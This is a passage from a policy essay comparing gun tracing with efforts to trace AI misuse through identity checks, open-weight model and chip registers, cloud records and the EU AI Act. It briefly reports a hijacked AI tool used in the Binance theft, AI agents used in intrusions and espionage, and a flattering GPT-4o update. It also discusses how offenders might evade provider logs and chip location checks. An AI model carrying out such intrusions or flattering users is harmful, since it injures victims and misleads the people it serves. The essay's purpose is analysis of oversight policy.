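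The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 also involved a hijacked AI tool, one that belonged to Binance. Futurism reported that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the takeover of the tool. In the Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the takeover was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

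Even a register of agents that worked perfectly would have identified only the victim in this case. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026), and must have relied on other evidence.

A hijacked agent's log may contain the attacker's instructions and show where the agent read them, whereas a stolen gun holds no record of the thief. Once investigators recognise that the instructions came from an outsider, they can look for whoever planted them. Until then, an innocent operator could come under suspicion.

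### How far identity checks close the gap

Providers can ask for more than an email address and a payment card. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring somebody to show a government identity document before an organisation could use some of its most advanced models through its programming interface. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

A limit like this mainly hinders people who need many accounts. If it had covered all 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's case, the people behind them would have needed about 6,000 identity documents to open them over a year. A fraudster who needs only one account needs only one document, which could be forged, borrowed or bought from someone short of money.

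Evidence from company formation suggests that many businesses don't carry out identity checks even when international standards call for them. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants seeking to set up anonymous companies and sent more than 7,400 emails to company-formation firms in 182 countries. In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any. Firms in rich countries such as the United States did worse than those in tax havens.

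That experiment is old, and some of the firms might have asked for documents later. It also measured only whether firms asked, not whether they could spot a forgery. But companies that resell access to AI models have the same incentive not to check, since a strict reseller loses customers to a lax one. A provider that checks its direct customers carefully may just push offenders towards resellers, unless it makes the resellers check too.

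In 2001, the audit office of the US Congress reported that its undercover investigators had used counterfeit driving licences to buy guns in all five states where they tried. The background check looked for a criminal record under the name on the licence, so buyers using invented names could pass.

An identity check makes it more likely that the record names a real person, but it does nothing to ensure that this person is the user. Licensed gun dealers must check every buyer's identity, yet straw purchasers still pass. An AI provider can do better only because it continues to see the account's activity after the check. If an account verified by a dentist in Ohio is suddenly used to scan foreign networks at night, the provider can suspend it and ask the dentist to prove who is using it. This would catch many stolen keys and some sold accounts. A straw account holder who is willing to repeat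 the identity check would still pass, but investigators would then have a real person to question, as they do after a straw purchase.

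## Guns and models produced outside the register

A gun trace depends on a manufacturer who marked the gun and a dealer who recorded the sale. Police usually have neither for a ghost gun, which is a privately made firearm without a commercial serial number. Open-weight AI models create a similar problem, because people can download the weights and run the model where no provider logs its use.

### The spread of ghost guns

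Americans have always made some guns at home. The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence, attributes the recent surge in homemade guns to companies selling kits of nearly finished parts. Federal law did not treat the kits as firearms, so the companies could sell them without serial numbers, background checks or sales records.

Police submitted 92,702 suspected ghost guns to ATF between 2017 and 2023, according to ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*. ATF can seldom trace these guns, but it counts them. The last column shows each year's count as a share of the total number of guns that police submitted.

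| Year | Suspected ghost guns | Share of all guns submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | 0.5% |
| 2018 | 2,648 | 0.7% |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 1.6% |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 2.1% |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 4.2% |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 5.2% |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5.3% |

Everytown puts ghost guns at 4% of traced crime guns over the whole period. That figure seems to compare them only with the 2.3 million guns that ATF traced to a buyer. They were about 3% of all the guns police submitted for tracing.

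ATF's *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms* reports a 1,000% increase in the number of ghost guns submitted by police between 2016 and 2021. The 2021 figure is nearly twelve times the 2017 figure, so all of that growth came after 2017. Some of the growth reflects better reporting, since ATF has been teaching police to recognise ghost guns. The totals are still too low because many police forces don't submit the ghost guns they find.

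By 2021, ghost guns had risen to about a fifth of crime guns in California. Laqueur and colleagues caution that some of the increase may come from police enforcing a 2019 state law that made owners register privately made guns. But The Trace also reports large increases in ghost guns in domestic violence cases and killings of police officers, which enforcement of that law wouldn't explain.

ATF's definition of ghost guns also covers small devices that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically. Police submitted 2,924 of them in 2022 and 5,816 in 2023. Excluding these devices, the ghost-gun total fell 11%, from about 24,300 to 21,700, in 2023, the first full year after a new federal rule took effect. ATF's breakdown by type of weapon contains fewer of the devices, so the actual fall may have been smaller.

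About 6% of the ghost guns were linked to a homicide or another violent crime, a smaller share than among traced guns in general. Police may seize many ghost guns from people whose only known offence is making or carrying one. Children aged 17 or under, who can't buy guns from a dealer, made up 6.0% of known possessors in 2022 and 2023, up from 3.8% in the previous five years.

Investigators sometimes find the makers without tracing a gun. In Columbus, Ohio, police looking into extremism among current and former members of the state's National Guard found social media posts by two men who were making and selling ghost guns. A search in March 2022 found several of the weapons, and one of the men said he had sold at least four finished guns. Police found these makers because they posted their views publicly, which most people selling illegal guns avoid doing.

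### The federal rule and the courts

Under a federal rule that took effect in August 2022, companies that make the kits or partly finished frames and receivers must get a licence, put serial numbers on their products and run background checks on buyers, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026). The rule covers only parts that buyers can readily turn into a working gun, according to the Department of Justice's *Frame and Receiver Rule Goes into Effect*. Licensed dealers must also mark any ghost gun they take into stock.

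People who may legally own guns can still buy a kit and finish it at home. The rule has little effect on someone who makes a gun without a commercial kit and never brings it to a dealer.

The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in March 2025, in Bondi v. VanDerStok. The case concerned ATF's authority to adopt the rule, and the court did not decide whether the rule was constitutional. In August 2026, Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held that the rule violated the Second Amendment right to bear arms and was too vague. His order protects only the manufacturer Defense Distributed and members of a gun-rights group, and covers only some of the company's products. Other companies must still obey the rule.

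The Trump administration has defended the rule in court but has wavered over whether to keep it. In April 2026 the Justice Department told courts that it planned to revise the rule, then told lawyers that no new rule was coming, then changed its mind again, according to the gun-rights site AmmoLand's *DOJ Reverse Course Again on Frames & Receivers Rule, New Rewrite Coming* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *DOJ silence in major gun cases tests Second Amendment advocates’ trust* (2026) reported that in late August the department was still considering whether to appeal O'Connor's decision.

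Another case could matter more for tracing. A jury convicted Jeremiah Deare of conspiring to deal in guns without a licence and of making false statements about dealers' records. In November 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *United States v. Deare* that the Second Amendment covers gun sales, and it sent his challenge to the licensing and record-keeping laws back to the trial court. The laws remain in force. If courts eventually struck down the record-keeping requirements, an ordinary new gun could have a valid serial number but no record of who bought it.

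### Why recoveries fell

California police reported 13,251 crime guns without serial numbers in 2021 and 8,877 in 2025, a fall of 33%, according to the California Department of Justice's *Crime Guns, Inspections, and Handguns in California* (2026). Some of these are very old guns, or ordinary guns whose owners removed the numbers. The state was already reporting around 1,200 a year in the early 2010s, before ghost guns became common.

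Falling crime is one possible explanation. The crime analyst Jeff Asher reports in *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story* (2026) that traces of all guns fell slightly in both 2024 and 2025, while crime was falling quickly and Americans were buying fewer guns. But California's police recovered nearly as many guns with serial numbers in 2025 (46,288) as in 2021 (47,221). A general decline in gun crime should have reduced recoveries of guns with and without serial numbers.

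Offenders don't seem to have replaced each ghost gun with an ordinary one, because recoveries of ordinary guns didn't rise. Falling crime could have lowered recoveries enough to hide some switching.

The federal rule can't be the only cause. California's figures peaked in 2021, the year before it took effect, and the state also brought lawsuits, stepped up enforcement and passed stricter laws. The company Polymer80 had made more than 88% of the ghost guns with an identifiable maker that were recovered at US crime scenes between 2017 and 2021. By 2024 it had effectively closed under pressure from lawsuits and the federal rule. An Everytown study of 34 cities found that recoveries of Polymer80 guns fell by 28% in 2023, according to The Smoking Gun, a site critical of the gun industry.

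Other cities also reported declines. Figures for nine cities in The Trace's article add up to 2,369 ghost guns in 2022 and 2,016 in 2023, a fall of 15%. Most of these numbers come from a court brief by cities that supported the rule, so they may not be typical.

Comparing kinds of ghost gun gives a better test. Regulating kit companies should reduce the number of guns made from kits but have little effect on 3D-printed ones, while a fall in crime should reduce both. New York police had seized 304 ghost guns by early August 2024, 168 by the same point in 2025 and 199 by the same point in 2026 (Kriegstein 2026, *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak*). The police credit lawsuits, enforcement and limits on shipments for the broader decline, but say they are still finding more 3D-printed guns. We would expect this if regulating kit companies worked, although the evidence is one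 police force's account of its own success.

A national survey provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. In *Privately made firearm in the US*, Fletcher, Azrael and Miller (2026) estimate that 2.9 million American adults owned about 10.1 million privately made guns in December 2024, and that roughly half of these guns had no serial number. Among owners who had acquired their latest one in the past two years, 69% said it had a serial number, compared with 54% of those who had acquired theirs earlier. The shares reporting a background check were 67% and 45%.

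The recent group had only 40 people, and the difference in serial numbers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The estimate of 10.1 million guns is also rough, since it comes from 138 owners. Still, about two-thirds of the guns came from kits or unfinished parts, so the rule covers the main sources. Police recover fewer than 1% of the unserialised guns in a year, which suggests most owners never use them in a crime that police learn about.

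David Pucino, a lawyer at the gun-control group Giffords, argues that kit sales collapsed because most buyers wanted to avoid the law rather than build a gun as a hobby. That may be true of many buyers, but hobbyists can't buy kits from a company that has closed. Former ATF officials quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Why law enforcement fears new ‘ghost gun’ bans won’t stop the surge* doubt that bans will do much unless prosecutors also pursue the people who carry and sell the guns.

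State laws, lawsuits and the federal rule probably each helped reduce the supply of ghost guns. These measures had a good chance of working because a few companies made most of the kits and each new gun required another kit.

### Why the same approach fails for model weights

The maker of an open-weight model is usually known, because companies publish these models under their own names and compete for attention. The missing information is who uses them.

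The developer's position is a bit like Polymer80's, so a government might require websites to check the identity of everyone who downloads a powerful model. But one person can download a model, copy it perfectly and pass it on. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gets about three million downloads a month. If one in 100,000 of those downloads led somebody to post a copy elsewhere (an invented rate), a single month would create 30 sources outside the records, any one of which would be enough for an offender.

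Shutting down the distributor wouldn't solve the problem either. Polymer80's closure cut off the supply of new kits, and police have gradually taken some of the old guns out of circulation, whereas copies of a model don't wear out. Offenders may eventually switch to a better model, but that doesn't help an investigator if the new one is open-weight too.

People also modify models and publish the results, which others modify again. These versions are hard to count because a site such as Hugging Face may list several compressed or converted versions of one model separately, and it doesn't list those that people keep on their own machines. The number of listings therefore doesn't show how many meaningfully different models exist or how many could help a criminal.

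Some users of open-weight models remain traceable. Chocron and colleagues give OpenRouter and Fireworks AI as examples of companies that offer these models through accounts. The researchers' method of planting canaries works there as it does with OpenAI or Anthropic, and fails only when the operator controls the machines that run the model. Many operators would prefer to use a hosting company because it saves them expense and technical work.

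The amount of work depends largely on the model's size. The memory needed to hold the weights is roughly:

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

If each parameter takes four bits, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary laptop can provide. A model with 120 billion needs about 60 gigabytes, which requires an expensive workstation or a data-centre chip. One with a trillion needs about 500 gigabytes, or seven chips with 80 gigabytes each, plus some memory for the text it is processing. Offenders who can't afford the chips could rent them. The cloud company would then have a customer record, but probably not a log of the prompts.

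### How long a capability stays traceable

The strongest models are usually hosted, so new capabilities tend to appear first on a provider's servers. Until an open-weight model catches up, offenders who want such a capability normally need an account, unless they are insiders or have stolen the weights. This lag is the closest AI equivalent of time-to-crime, because it limits how long investigators can count on account records. But unlike a short time-to-crime, which makes a gun easier to trace, a short lag makes AI misuse harder to trace.

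Researchers can measure the lag by counting the months between a hosted model first reaching a certain score on a test and an open-weight model matching it. The result depends heavily on the test. Developers can train a model to do well on a popular benchmark, so an open-weight model may appear to have caught up while still being much worse at, say, breaking into a well-defended network. Developers can also shorten the real lag by training on a stronger model's answers, as Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing.

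A single figure for the lag would hide large differences between crimes. Romance scammers don't need the newest model, because open-weight models have been able to write fluent messages for years. Someone attempting a difficult intrusion has more reason to use the strongest hosted model. But open-weight models are already useful in cybersecurity too. Hugging Face used one to analyse the attack on its own systems.

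The lag also matters less if offenders are slow to switch. Suppose that criminals use a new hacking capability at a steady rate for two years, and that open-weight models match it after six months. If every offender then moved to a private machine, providers' logs would cover only a quarter of the misuse. If half of them stayed with hosted models, the logs would cover about 63%. If the lag were a year and everyone switched at the end of it, the logs would cover 50%. In this invented example, keeping half the offenders on hosted models increases coverage more than doubling the lag does.

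Stricter identity checks make providers' records more useful, but also give offenders another reason to switch to models outside the register. Something similar may have happened with guns, since Laqueur and colleagues note that ghost guns have been especially common in states with strict gun laws.

It would help to know how soon after a model's release someone first misuses it. If most misuse started within weeks, even a short lag would leave a useful record. But the first documented case could come long after the first actual one. With a hosted model, the recorded date depends on when the provider noticed. Misuse of an open-weight model might go undocumented until police seize the right computer or a security researcher finds the model inside malicious software.

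### Which models offenders use

Several of the best-documented cases, including the espionage campaign that used Claude Code and the intrusions into Mexican government bodies, involve hosted models. Chocron and colleagues argue that malicious operators, like other users, choose these models because they are convenient and the most capable. Some platforms already connect hosted models to speech and calling services, which gives telephone scammers another reason to use them.

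These cases don't show what share of misuse happens on hosted models, because no company monitors the models people run on their own hardware.

The bias could be enormous. If h is the true share of misuse on hosted models, and investigators discover a fraction a of hosted cases and b of the rest, then:

hosted share of known cases = ha / (ha + (1 − h)b)

Suppose that misuse is split equally between hosted and self-hosted models, and that investigators discover 20% of the hosted cases but only 2% of the self-hosted ones. Hosted models would then account for 91% of known cases. A reader who assumed the published reports were representative would conclude that self-hosted models accounted for little of the misuse.

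Ghost guns are much easier to count than unregistered AI models. An officer who recovers one can see that it has no serial number, so police at least know how many of the guns they find are untraceable. The victim of an AI agent often can't tell what kind of model the agent was using. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't tell at first.

A fairer estimate would start with victims' reports instead of providers' logs. Investigators could plant canaries for a random sample of the scam agents that victims report and ask every major provider to search for them. If providers found 70 out of 100, at least some of the remaining 30 would probably be running on private machines. Others would have been missed because the canary failed or the hosting company refused to take part, so 30% would be closer to an upper limit on the share running on private machines than an estimate of it.

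### Should open-weight releases go on a register?

A register could still record who published each model, when they released it, its cryptographic hash and which earlier model it came from. If police seized a computer with a model on it, they could use the hash to identify an exact copy quickly. For a modified copy, the register would give them a list of possible parents to test. If researchers found that a model was unusually good at helping people commit fraud, the record of its descendants would show which other publishers and hosting companies to warn.

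None of this identifies the user. If police already have the suspect's computer, they probably have better evidence of who committed the crime than the name of the company that trained the model. If they don't, a register entry leads them to a publisher who may not know who downloaded the model, let alone who was later given a copy.

The burden would also fall mostly on people who aren't misusing anything. A large company could easily fill in a form for each release. A student who publishes ten slightly different versions of a model in an afternoon would have to fill in ten forms or stop publishing. Someone who had modified a model to commit fraud would have no reason to publish it, and a foreign publisher might ignore the requirement.

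Exempting small modifications would reduce the burden of registration. But a criminal's version might need very little extra training, so the record of derivatives could easily omit the versions that investigators most want to find.

There is a reasonable case for registering major open-weight releases to identify models and warn people about them, but a weak case for doing so to trace misuse. Requirements on the companies that host these models would do more to trace misuse, because those companies have user accounts and can keep logs. Such requirements would still miss offenders who run models on their own hardware, and these offenders may become more common as smaller models improve.

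## Registers of chips and cloud computing

Nobody can keep track of every copy of an open-weight model, so some researchers have proposed tracking the chips instead. Chips look much easier to register than software. They are physical objects that people have to ship. A few companies, led by Nvidia, design nearly all the advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, so a register could start with good records from a handful of firms. Each chip can have a serial number and a secret key in its hardware that lets other computers confirm its identity over a network.

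Most plans for chip registers aim to keep restricted chips out of China or to let governments see who is training very large models. They have little to do with tracing fraud or hacking.

### The steps of a chip register

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described an early design for assuring governments that nobody was using large numbers of chips for a training run that broke agreed rules. Software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and developers would keep enough records to show inspectors how their training had produced those weights. Governments would also monitor the supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock of untracked chips. The design would not apply to consumer devices.

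A complete chip register would need roughly these steps:

1. The factory records each chip's serial number and the company that ordered it.
2. The seller records the buyer and the country where the chip is supposed to go.
3. An owner who resells the chip reports the new owner.
4. A trusted server regularly contacts the chip and estimates how far away it is.
5. Inspectors visit the data centre and compare the serial numbers there with the register.
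6. When a chip breaks or becomes obsolete, the owner proves that somebody has destroyed it.

The United States has rules for part of the first step. Chip factories and packaging companies must make extra checks under *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department. If an advanced chip's designer is not on an approved or authorised list, the factory must presume that the chip is a restricted one meant for data centres. In November 2026 the bureau narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

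Resale is an obvious weak point, as it is for guns, and the retirement of chips could be another. If 5% of the chips in a 10,000-chip data centre failed each year (an invented rate), the owner would write off 500 a year. A dishonest owner could also write off some working chips and sell them, and a register that relied on the owner's reports would list those chips as scrap.

### Checking where a chip is

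Unlike a gun, a chip that is connected to a network can keep answering questions after the sale. In a ping-based location check, a server in a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. The delay puts an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a request and gets a reply 2 milliseconds later, the chip can be at most 200 kilometres away. A reply from a chip in Guangzhou, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can slow a reply down but can't speed it up, so a distant chip can't appear to be nearby unless somebody extracts its secret key and uses the key on a computer near the server.

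Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that these checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in.

The easiest way to defeat the check is to disconnect the chip. The register would then show only that the chip had stopped responding, and somebody would have to find out whether it had broken, was in storage or had left the country. This is still useful, because inspectors can't visit every data centre and would know where to look first. If 500 chips from the same delivery stopped responding in one week, inspectors would have good reason to investigate quickly.

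The chip industry has disagreed about whether location checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Nvidia, one of its members, had privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said the company never put this in writing. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have already demonstrated delay-based location checks on Nvidia's H100 chips.

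Nvidia has since made the objection hard to defend. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its free tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that buy AI chips and rent them out. The tool combines data from the servers with signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

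Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites in person. But Nvidia has sold millions of data-centre chips, and it has not said when the requirement will start. It would also be policing its own customers, which gives it a commercial reason not to investigate them closely.

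### The US Chip Security Act

The bill the industry association objected to is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to start requiring a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or move between foreign countries. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether anyone had illegally diverted the chip.

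The act may not require electronic tracking, although it is known as a tracking bill. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several options, including ping-based checks, on-site audits, and periodic certificates from an American company confirming that all its chips are accounted for. The certificate option applies only if the company keeps the chips under continuous and secure control. With pings, an authority could notice within days that a chip had gone missing, whereas a yearly audit might not reveal the loss until eleven months later.

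Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's version calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be unannounced. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is a good one, because a data centre that knows the date of an inspection can borrow chips to fill the gaps or remove chips it shouldn't have.

The bill would also make chipmakers report possible diversion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. This reporting requirement could matter more than the choice of mechanism, because a manufacturer that suspects a customer of diverting chips may currently prefer not to find out.

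As of early December 2026, the act was close to becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, and that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Even if the act passes this month, the Commerce Department might not require anything of exporters until late 2027.

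### What is known about smuggling

Estimates of AI chip smuggling are very rough. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. It relied on scattered evidence such as press reports because no authority counts smuggled chips. The range is so wide that the next estimate might not show the effect of a policy that halved smuggling.

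In November 2025 the US Justice Department charged four people who had allegedly bought Nvidia chips through a Florida company called Janford Realtor and sent them to China via Malaysia and Thailand. Despite its name, the company did no property business. A front company like this acts as a straw purchaser, buying chips on behalf of someone else.

In a Texas case the department announced the following month, workers had allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, Sandkyan. Relabeling a chip might fool a customs officer, but it wouldn't change the key inside.

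A much larger case followed in March 2026, when the department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. At an assumed cost of roughly $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 62,000 chips. If the charges are true, this one group planned to move nearly half the think tank's middle estimate for all of 2024, though possibly over more than a year.

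These cases suggest that a list of first buyers would be easy to get around, though they don't show what share of smuggling the authorities detect. A gun trace starts when police recover the gun, but American investigators can't enter a data centre in China to read the chips' serial numbers. A chip register therefore depends much more on noticing that a chip has left its approved location than on tracing it afterwards.

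Whistleblowers could also help, since employees may see smuggled chips being shipped. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). The House had not yet voted on it.

### Identity checks by cloud companies

People can rent computing power without owning any chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make cloud companies check who their largest AI customers are, keep records and report high-risk ones. The checks would apply only above a threshold of compute, which officials would adjust over time to cover only the most advanced developers. Egan and Heim also wanted other countries to adopt similar rules, since customers could otherwise rent abroad.

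In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without making the rule final.

The main new American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is instead meant to stop companies from getting around export controls by using chips remotely in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). As Morrison Foerster explain, exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country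 under a US arms embargo.

The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, which makes it harder to stay below the limit by splitting the work. Data centres that were already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

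The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because somebody might divert them. An American reseller with a base in Malaysia told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance.

This licensing rule depends on where a customer's parent company is based and how much compute the customer uses. It was not designed to identify a fraudster in Ohio or London. It may still improve the records, because a data centre's operator can't tell whether the centre is over the limit without knowing who its large customers are. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that Nvidia goes further, asking neoclouds for their customers' names and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips.

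### The compute needed for training and for misuse

A record of who owns or rents many chips can help identify who trained a large model. It is far less likely to identify who misused one, because misuse takes little compute.

Developers of the strongest models rarely publish how much compute they used. Outside estimates for the largest models of 2025 were around 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so suppose that a frontier model now takes 10²⁷. For an agent, a reasonable approximation is:

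operations = 2 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

Suppose an agent spends eight hours breaking into a company's network. It reads and writes 10 million tokens, and its model uses 200 billion parameters for each one. This takes 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, but software never uses all of that capacity. The table assumes that training uses 40% of it and the agent uses 10%.

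| | Training a frontier model | One eight-hour intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Time on a single H100 | About 700 million hours | About 11 hours |
| Time on 760 H100s | About 100 years | Under a minute |

By this estimate, training the model takes as much computation as 250 million intrusions. The model size and the number of tokens are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of many thousands to change the conclusion. A criminal group that ran 1,000 such intrusions in a month would need only about 15 chips.

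A company would need roughly 200,000 H100s, or fewer of a newer chip, to train the model in five months. Very few organisations own or rent that many, so a register of large clusters would leave only a short list of suspects. The register might not add much, though, because a data centre of that size uses as much electricity as a small city and is hard to hide anyway. If a cloud company owned the cluster, investigators would also need its customer records to find out who had trained the model.

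The same register would be almost useless for the intrusion. If the agent used a hosted model, the chips belonged to the provider or its cloud company and were probably serving many other customers at the same time. The register would lead investigators to a company they could have found more easily in other ways, and only that company's logs could identify the account. If the agent ran on private hardware, a small model might have needed only a laptop, which no serious proposal would register.

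Shavit's snapshots wouldn't fill this gap either. A snapshot taken during the intrusion would contain the model's weights, which are the same whether somebody is using the model to attack a hospital or write a school report.

### What cloud records can add after an incident

Cloud companies' ordinary records could still help investigators once they know about an incident. The victim of an intrusion often has the network address it came from. If the address belongs to a cloud company, that company can usually look up which customer was renting the machine at the time of the attack, how the customer paid, and which addresses the customer logged in from. This works whether or not the machine had an AI chip, and regardless of how much compute the attacker used.

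The customer may not be the attacker, as with the hijacked Modal application in the Hugging Face intrusion. The machine that sent the attack may also have only relayed messages from a model running elsewhere. Investigators would then have to trace the connection through a second company's records, and perhaps a third's.

Better identity checks would make the payment trail more reliable, but a threshold like the one Egan and Heim proposed would exempt the customers who matter here. At about $3 an hour, 11 hours on an H100 costs $33, which a thief could easily charge to a stolen card. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have covered even the smallest foreign customers, but it would also have made cloud companies collect identity details from a huge number of students and small businesses abroad who only wanted to run a website.

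## What existing and proposed AI registers record

Investigators of AI misuse mostly want to know who was running a particular system at a particular time. Existing government registers list models, products or companies, so they seldom contain this information. Some bills drafted in 2026 would come closer to providing it because they deal with agents.

### National registers of AI models

When Hadfield and colleagues proposed a national register in 2023, officials knew only what AI companies chose to publish. Under the plan, a developer would confidentially report a large model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities to a secure government office, but would not hand over the model itself. The law would also forbid anyone to deploy or use an unregistered model, giving customers a reason to ask for proof of registration.

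McKernon and colleagues worked out many of the details a year later. Developers would register a model before releasing it to the public, then confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would describe the company and the model's size, architecture, training data, training compute, security and test results. Developers who didn't comply would be fined a percentage of their annual turnover. Developers wouldn't need a licence or have to meet any safety standard.

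Nearly everything on the list describes the model or its maker. One item, a summary of how the company monitors its model after release, could help with tracing. If the summary covered how long the company keeps its logs, police would know in advance how quickly they had to act.

Investigators seldom lack the developer's name. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion and other alleged attacks. OpenAI had already disclosed its role in the intrusion, so the state didn't need a model register to know whom to sue.

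Hadfield and colleagues expect that most people who comply will mean no harm, and that this will help expose companies that try to avoid registering. That is plausible for a company training a huge model, because such training is hard to hide. But it would not expose a fraudster who uses a registered model.

Some registers in other fields name the people who handle a dangerous item. McKernon and colleagues describe the register kept under the US Federal Select Agent Program, for which laboratories must disclose who has access to certain dangerous substances. Officials also run background checks on key people. If a sample went missing, investigators could start with a short list of names. A similar list for a popular hosted model would contain millions of names, which the provider already has in its account records.

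A model register could also have trouble keeping up with new versions. McKernon and colleagues would let developers group models into families and maintain full details only for the most capable ones. This saves paperwork, but an investigator may need to know exactly which version was running. In April 2025, OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update and withdrew it within a week, and that week could have fallen between two of the register's deadlines.

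Choosing the threshold for registration is also difficult. Hadfield and colleagues suggested setting it near or slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Open-weight models that run on a single workstation now outperform GPT-4 on many tests. A capability threshold at that level would therefore cover a great many models and their modified versions, while a training-compute threshold would miss some of the models that criminals can most easily run in private.

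### The European Union's two lists

The EU's AI Act provides for a database of "high-risk" systems, and the public can search most of it. A system's risk category depends mainly on its use, and the law's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and policing. As Blycha and colleagues explain, a provider must register itself and the system before putting it on the market or into service. A provider must also register if it decides that its system isn't high-risk even though the use is on the list, so a company can't stay out of the database by making that judgment about its own product.

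Each entry gives the provider's contact details, the system's purpose and the countries where it is available. Public authorities that use a high-risk system must also register, although police and border agencies do so in a section closed to the public. If a welfare office uses such a system, the database can show which office it is, but not which official used the system or when.

The registration duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for the listed uses until as late as December 2027. It is too early to tell how many of the systems that belong in the database will appear there.

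Blycha and colleagues object that the register records that a system exists and who provides it, but has no connection to what the system does. If an employer's screening software wrongly rejected 500 job applicants in March, its entry would look the same in April as it did in February. They add that the register omits the data a system works on and probably most AI agents, because their uses aren't on the list. A romance scammer's agent, for example, wouldn't be in it.

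The EU database doesn't record how AI systems are used, just as a car register doesn't record how people drive. A car register is still useful because a witness can read the number plate at the scene, but the EU database has no equivalent of the plate.

Other parts of the Act would help more with tracing than the register would. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and companies must generally keep those logs for at least six months, compared with the 30 days for which OpenAI normally keeps its logs. An investigator could use the register to find out which company to ask for the logs.

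The Act has a separate procedure for the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A frontier model trained with 10²⁷ operations would be at 100 times that threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold. This duty began on 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

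The Commission must also publish a list of these models. Like the American proposals, the list identifies developers, most of which were already well known.

### China and New York

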